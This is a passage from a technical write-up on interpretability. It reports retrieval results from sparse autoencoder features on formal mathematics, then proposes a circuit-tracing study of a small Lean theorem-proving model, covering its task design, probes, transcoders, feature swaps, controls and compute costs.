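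The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks. A correct match in first place counts as 1, in second place as 1/2, in third place as 1/3, and so on.

| Method | Isabelle | HOL Light | Metamath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best string matching | 0.825 | 0.741 | 0.615 |
| Gemma's activations | 0.912 | 0.539 | 0.210 |
| Random dictionary, weighted | 0.865 | 0.349 | 0.146 |
| SAE features, unweighted | 0.882 | 0.493 | 0.095 |
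| SAE features, weighted | 0.961 | 0.898 | 0.661 |

The improvement needs both the learned features and the weighting. The random dictionary control shows that a wide, sparse code isn't enough by itself. However, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model trained specifically for retrieval, scored higher still on these tasks, at 0.97 to 0.99. Yang and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised the problems.

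This result shows that the features carry information about mathematical content that persists when the notation changes. But the method uses features from a single layer, computes no links between them, and makes no interventions. Gemma also does not prove any theorems in these experiments.

Searches of arXiv and the web in late 2026 found no published feature circuit of a Lean-proving model. In *What Helps Agentic Lean Provers?*, Ammanamanchi uses "attribution study" to mean a test of which external tools help a prover. Gemini models solved 5 to 8 of 100 tasks with feedback from Lean's compiler, and none when they wrote a single proof without it.

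### A proposed task

What follows is a proposal for finding and testing such a circuit. Nobody has reported running this study.

The open provers that researchers usually compare aren't small. The strongest model in *TheoremBench* (2026), DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, has 7 billion parameters, and the runner-up has 8 billion. Choosing between two rules is far easier than proving the theorems in that benchmark, so a four-layer model trained on generated proofs should be able to learn it. If each symbol had its own token, the model would choose the rule in a single prediction, between "h1" and "h2" after "exact".

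The basic pair consists of the proof state above, where the correct step is "exact h1 hp", and a version with hr : R in place of hp : P, where it is "exact h2 hr". The names hp and hr give the answer away, because a model could learn to write h1 whenever it sees "hp". The training data should therefore name the available proof at random. Swapping the premises of the two rules gives four cases:

| Rules | Available proof | Correct step |
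|---|---|---|
| h1 : P → Q, h2 : R → Q | hp : P | exact h1 hp |
| h1 : P → Q, h2 : R → Q | hr : R | exact h2 hr |
| h1 : R → Q, h2 : P → Q | hp : P | exact h2 hp |
| h1 : R → Q, h2 : P → Q | hr : R | exact h1 hr |

With 20 letters, there are 6,840 ways to fill the places of P, Q and R. Multiplying by two for the available premise and six for the order of the hypotheses gives 82,080 prompts, few enough to run them all and check every answer in Lean. The researcher would train the model on some combinations of letters and test it on others. The study should continue only if the model is nearly perfect on the held-out combinations, since guessing would get 50% right.

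A model could solve the basic pair by detecting repetition, because the correct rule is the one whose premise letter appears again elsewhere. Adding h4 : R → S to the first prompt makes R appear twice too, without making R available. The model could also ignore the goal, because both rules conclude Q. Another set of prompts should therefore contain two rules with the same premise and different conclusions, such as P → Q and P → S, and change only the goal within each pair. Without that set, the search for a circuit would miss any feature that depends only on the goal, since that feature would be equally active on both prompts of every pair.

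### The probe and the dictionaries

The researcher would next train linear probes at each layer and several token positions to tell whether P or R is available. If the training set contained only the first two rows of the table, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the model is about to write h1. Across all four rows, "P is available" and "the answer is h1" are independent, so detecting the answer would not help the probe.

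The four rows also help to locate the step that combines the facts. Let $a = 1$ if P is available and $-1$ if R is, and let $b = 1$ if h1 is the rule with premise P and $-1$ if h2 is. The answer is h1 exactly when $ab = 1$. A linear rule on $a$ and $b$ gets at most three of the four cases right. If the activations at some layer held only $a$ and $b$, each along its own direction, a linear probe for the answer would fail there. The layer where the probe begins to succeed is a good place to look for the combining step, provided the same probe fails on an untrained copy of the model, whose random nonlinearities might also mix the two facts.

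To build a graph, the researcher would train a transcoder for each MLP on a wide range of proof states and then put the transcoders in place of the MLPs. The average loss over all tokens is a poor measure of the damage. If the rule's name is one of 25 tokens in an example, an average increase of 0.05 could hide an increase of 1.25 at that token, enough to cut the probability of the correct rule from 99% to about 28%. The study should instead report accuracy on the rule's name and the change in

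$$m = \mathrm{logit}(\text{h1}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{h2})$$

If $m$ averages 4 on prompts whose answer is h1 and falls to 3 with the transcoders in place, then a quarter of the preference for h1 depends on something the transcoders miss. Training each transcoder twice, from different random starts, would show which features are stable.

### Tracing from the rule and from the probe

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open library that builds attribution graphs with the method of Ameisen and colleagues. It can trace the difference between two logits, so one graph would explain $m$. Tracing the difference removes features that raise both names' logits equally, such as a feature for "a hypothesis name comes next". A second graph would end at the probe's direction, which the current version of the library also allows. Features that appear in both graphs would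 be the best candidates for carrying information about the available premise to the choice of rule.

An analysis that freezes attention could miss the most important step here if the model attends from "exact" to the rule whose premise matches the available proof and copies that rule's name. The researcher should patch the queries and keys of the relevant heads between paired prompts, and attribute their attention scores to pairs of features. If attention does all the matching, the transcoder features may explain little.

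### Grouping the features automatically

Reading a graph and grouping its features by hand takes an experienced researcher about two hours per prompt. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, replaced this work with fixed rules. For a prompt such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model writes four or five related prompts, and the method records where each feature is most active on them. The rules then assign each feature one of four roles:

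- detecting one particular word, such as "Texas"
- detecting a family of related words
- representing a relationship, with activity spread over the whole prompt
- promoting a word that is about to come, such as "Austin"

The method groups features that have the same role and the same associated word. In Gemma 2 2B, it placed 458 of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph into eight groups. These groups carried 53% of the influence from input to output, while a human-made version with 21 features in five groups carried 30%.

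To test the groups, they suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another. The model named the new state's capital for 72.8% of 2,450 state pairs. The success rate was 0.7% with random features matched in number and layer, and 4.2% with features chosen only for their influence in the graph. In three other domains, the success rate with the groups was 77.8% for fictional characters and their authors, 41.7% for products and company founders, and 18.9% for paintings and painters.

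These rates come from a test that favours the method. A pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and the researchers searched for a better amplification strength when the default failed. The random control used the same search but only three sets of features per pair. Some combinations also included features that directly promote the answer, so a success doesn't always show that the model used the intermediate state.

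In the Lean task, a program could generate all 82,080 related prompts, and the researcher could record each feature's activity on every prompt, much as an operand plot does for addition. A group labelled "P is available" should be active whenever a hypothesis proves P, regardless of the hypothesis's name and position, and inactive when P appears only inside a rule.

### Predicting the effect of a swap

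The main experiment would copy the activations of the "P is available" and "R is available" groups from a prompt that supplies R into one that supplies P. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein similarly moved SAE features between runs with and without a chain of thought in Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. Copying natural values is preferable to using extreme ones, which could affect the answer in ways that normal activity never does. For example, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues changed Gemma's answer from Austin to Sacramento by multiplying its Texas features by −4 and setting California features to ten times their usual value.

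The researcher should write down the predictions before running the swap. In the first row of the table, the model should switch from h1 to h2. The only proof named in the prompt is still hp, so the full output should be "exact h2 hp", which Lean rejects. This failure is expected because the edit gives the model a false premise. If the model writes "exact h2 hr" instead, the swapped features must also carry the name of the proof.

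The same swap should have the opposite effect in the third row, where the correct answer is h2 and replacing P with R should change it to h1. A group of features that only promotes the token "h2" would pass the test in the first row but fail it in the third.

The size of the effect can be measured as

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{edited}} - m_{\text{original}}}{m_{\text{paired}} - m_{\text{original}}}$$

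If $m$ is 4 on the original prompt, −4 on its pair and −1 after the swap, the effect is $-5/-8 = 0.625$. As a control, the researcher would swap the same number of random features in each layer, chosen so that their activations are similar and the total change to the residual stream is equally large. Another control should match the features' influence in the graph.

The researcher should then repeat the swaps with unfamiliar letters, different orders of hypotheses, extra rules and longer chains. For example, h1 : P → S and h2 : S → Q could form one chain to Q, and h3 : R → T and h4 : T → Q could form a rival chain. If P is available, the correct step is "exact h2 (h1 hp)". This step starts with the last rule in the chain, so the model has to compute that S is provable before it writes anything. Applying a probe for S at every token, as in Vompa and Tammet's experiments, could show where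 this conclusion becomes readable. If the circuit has the right intermediate steps, swapping the features for S should change the first rule to h4 only if the swap also makes the model represent T as provable.

### A fair comparison with the probe

The probe and the circuit should compete on the same prompts, with the same labels and the same split into training, validation and test data. For classification, logistic regression would predict the model's choice of rule from each of these inputs:

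- the model's activations at the layers and positions that the circuit covers
- the activations of the circuit's features
- an equal number of random features
- an equal number of MLP neurons, chosen with the same attribution method

The neurons matter because Arora and colleagues found circuits of neurons as sparse as circuits of SAE features, and neurons need no dictionary training. All four classifiers should use the same range of regularisation strengths and be run on the test set only once. Lugoloobi and colleagues followed this procedure for linear and nonlinear probes. In one setting, where the probes predicted the success of GPT-OSS-20B, switching from a linear to a nonlinear probe raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.76. If the circuit's features were given to a nonlinear classifier and the other inputs to linear ones, a gap of that size could be mistaken for an advantage of the circuit.

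The circuit probably won't classify better than the probe, since its features are computed from the same activations. It should have a better chance at predicting the effects of interventions. To compare them fairly, the researcher would also shift the activations along the probe's direction until the probe's score matches its score on the paired prompt. This shift would be made at the same layers and positions as the feature swap, with the same total size of change. The researcher would then use both methods to predict the model's output for several hundred held-out edits.

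On the basic task, the shifted probe may do as well as the circuit, because the available premise is a single bit. The longer chains are a better test because a circuit, unlike a single probe for the available premise, could also predict the effect of switching off an intermediate conclusion such as S.

### Results that would count against the circuit

The study needs thresholds set in advance. It might require the swap to change the chosen rule on at least 80% of 500 held-out pairs and the random features to change it on fewer than 5%. The sampling error on the 80% figure would be about 2 points. Several outcomes would refute or narrow the proposed circuit:

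| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Matched random features change the answer about as often | The selected features have no special role |
| The swap favours h2 in both the first and the third row | The features promote a token and don't represent a premise |
| The model still succeeds with new letters, but the swap fails | The circuit covers only familiar letters |
| Accuracy survives the removal of the circuit | The model has another route to the answer |
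| The circuit has low faithfulness, or error nodes carry most of the effect | Important parts are missing |
| A circuit from another attribution method predicts the edits better | The proposed links are probably wrong |

If the probe's direction predicts every edit as well as the circuit does, the circuit may still be correct, but it wasn't worth the extra work on this task.

### Tools and cost

A four-layer model of width 256 has about 3 million weights outside its token embeddings. Transcoders with 2,048 features per layer would add about 4 million. Storing the inputs and outputs of all four MLPs for 20 million tokens, at two bytes per number, would take about 82 gigabytes. A researcher with one graphics card could manage this.

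Work on an even smaller model supports this estimate. Researchers trained SAEs on the embeddings and the output of every layer of a four-layer character model with 216,000 weights, using Shakespeare's plays as training text. Inserting the SAE at any one layer raised the loss by less than 0.05, with about ten features active at a time. The researchers then searched for small circuits by replacing omitted features with values from similar contexts in the training data. On one prompt, this gave a circuit of 20 features, compared with 59 when they set omitted features to zero. The replacement method is slow because it searches the whole training set, but this is less of a problem for a model this small.

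The alternative is to fine-tune an existing model on Lean proofs and reuse public transcoders. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists transcoders for Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models from 270 million parameters up. It also links to a demonstration that applies transcoders from the base Gemma 2 2B to the instruction-tuned version. Fine-tuning may change the features a model uses, so the researcher would have to remeasure how much performance the transcoders lose.

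Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues recommend at least 15 gigabytes of graphics memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 for larger models. A custom model needs its own transcoders in the library's format and a set of example texts for every feature. The library's faster backend supports only certain architectures, so a small model built for this study should copy a common one, such as Llama's.

Cross-layer transcoders need much more compute and storage at this scale. With *CLT-Forge*, training one for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 136 GPU-hours. Compression reduced the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Because the prover has only four layers, ordinary transcoders are probably a better starting point.

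A researcher could use Qwen3-1.7B to include attention in the graph. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers graphs for this model that also contain sparse attention units, developed by the research group OpenMOSS. A version of the model fine-tuned on Lean proofs would be a sensible second subject.
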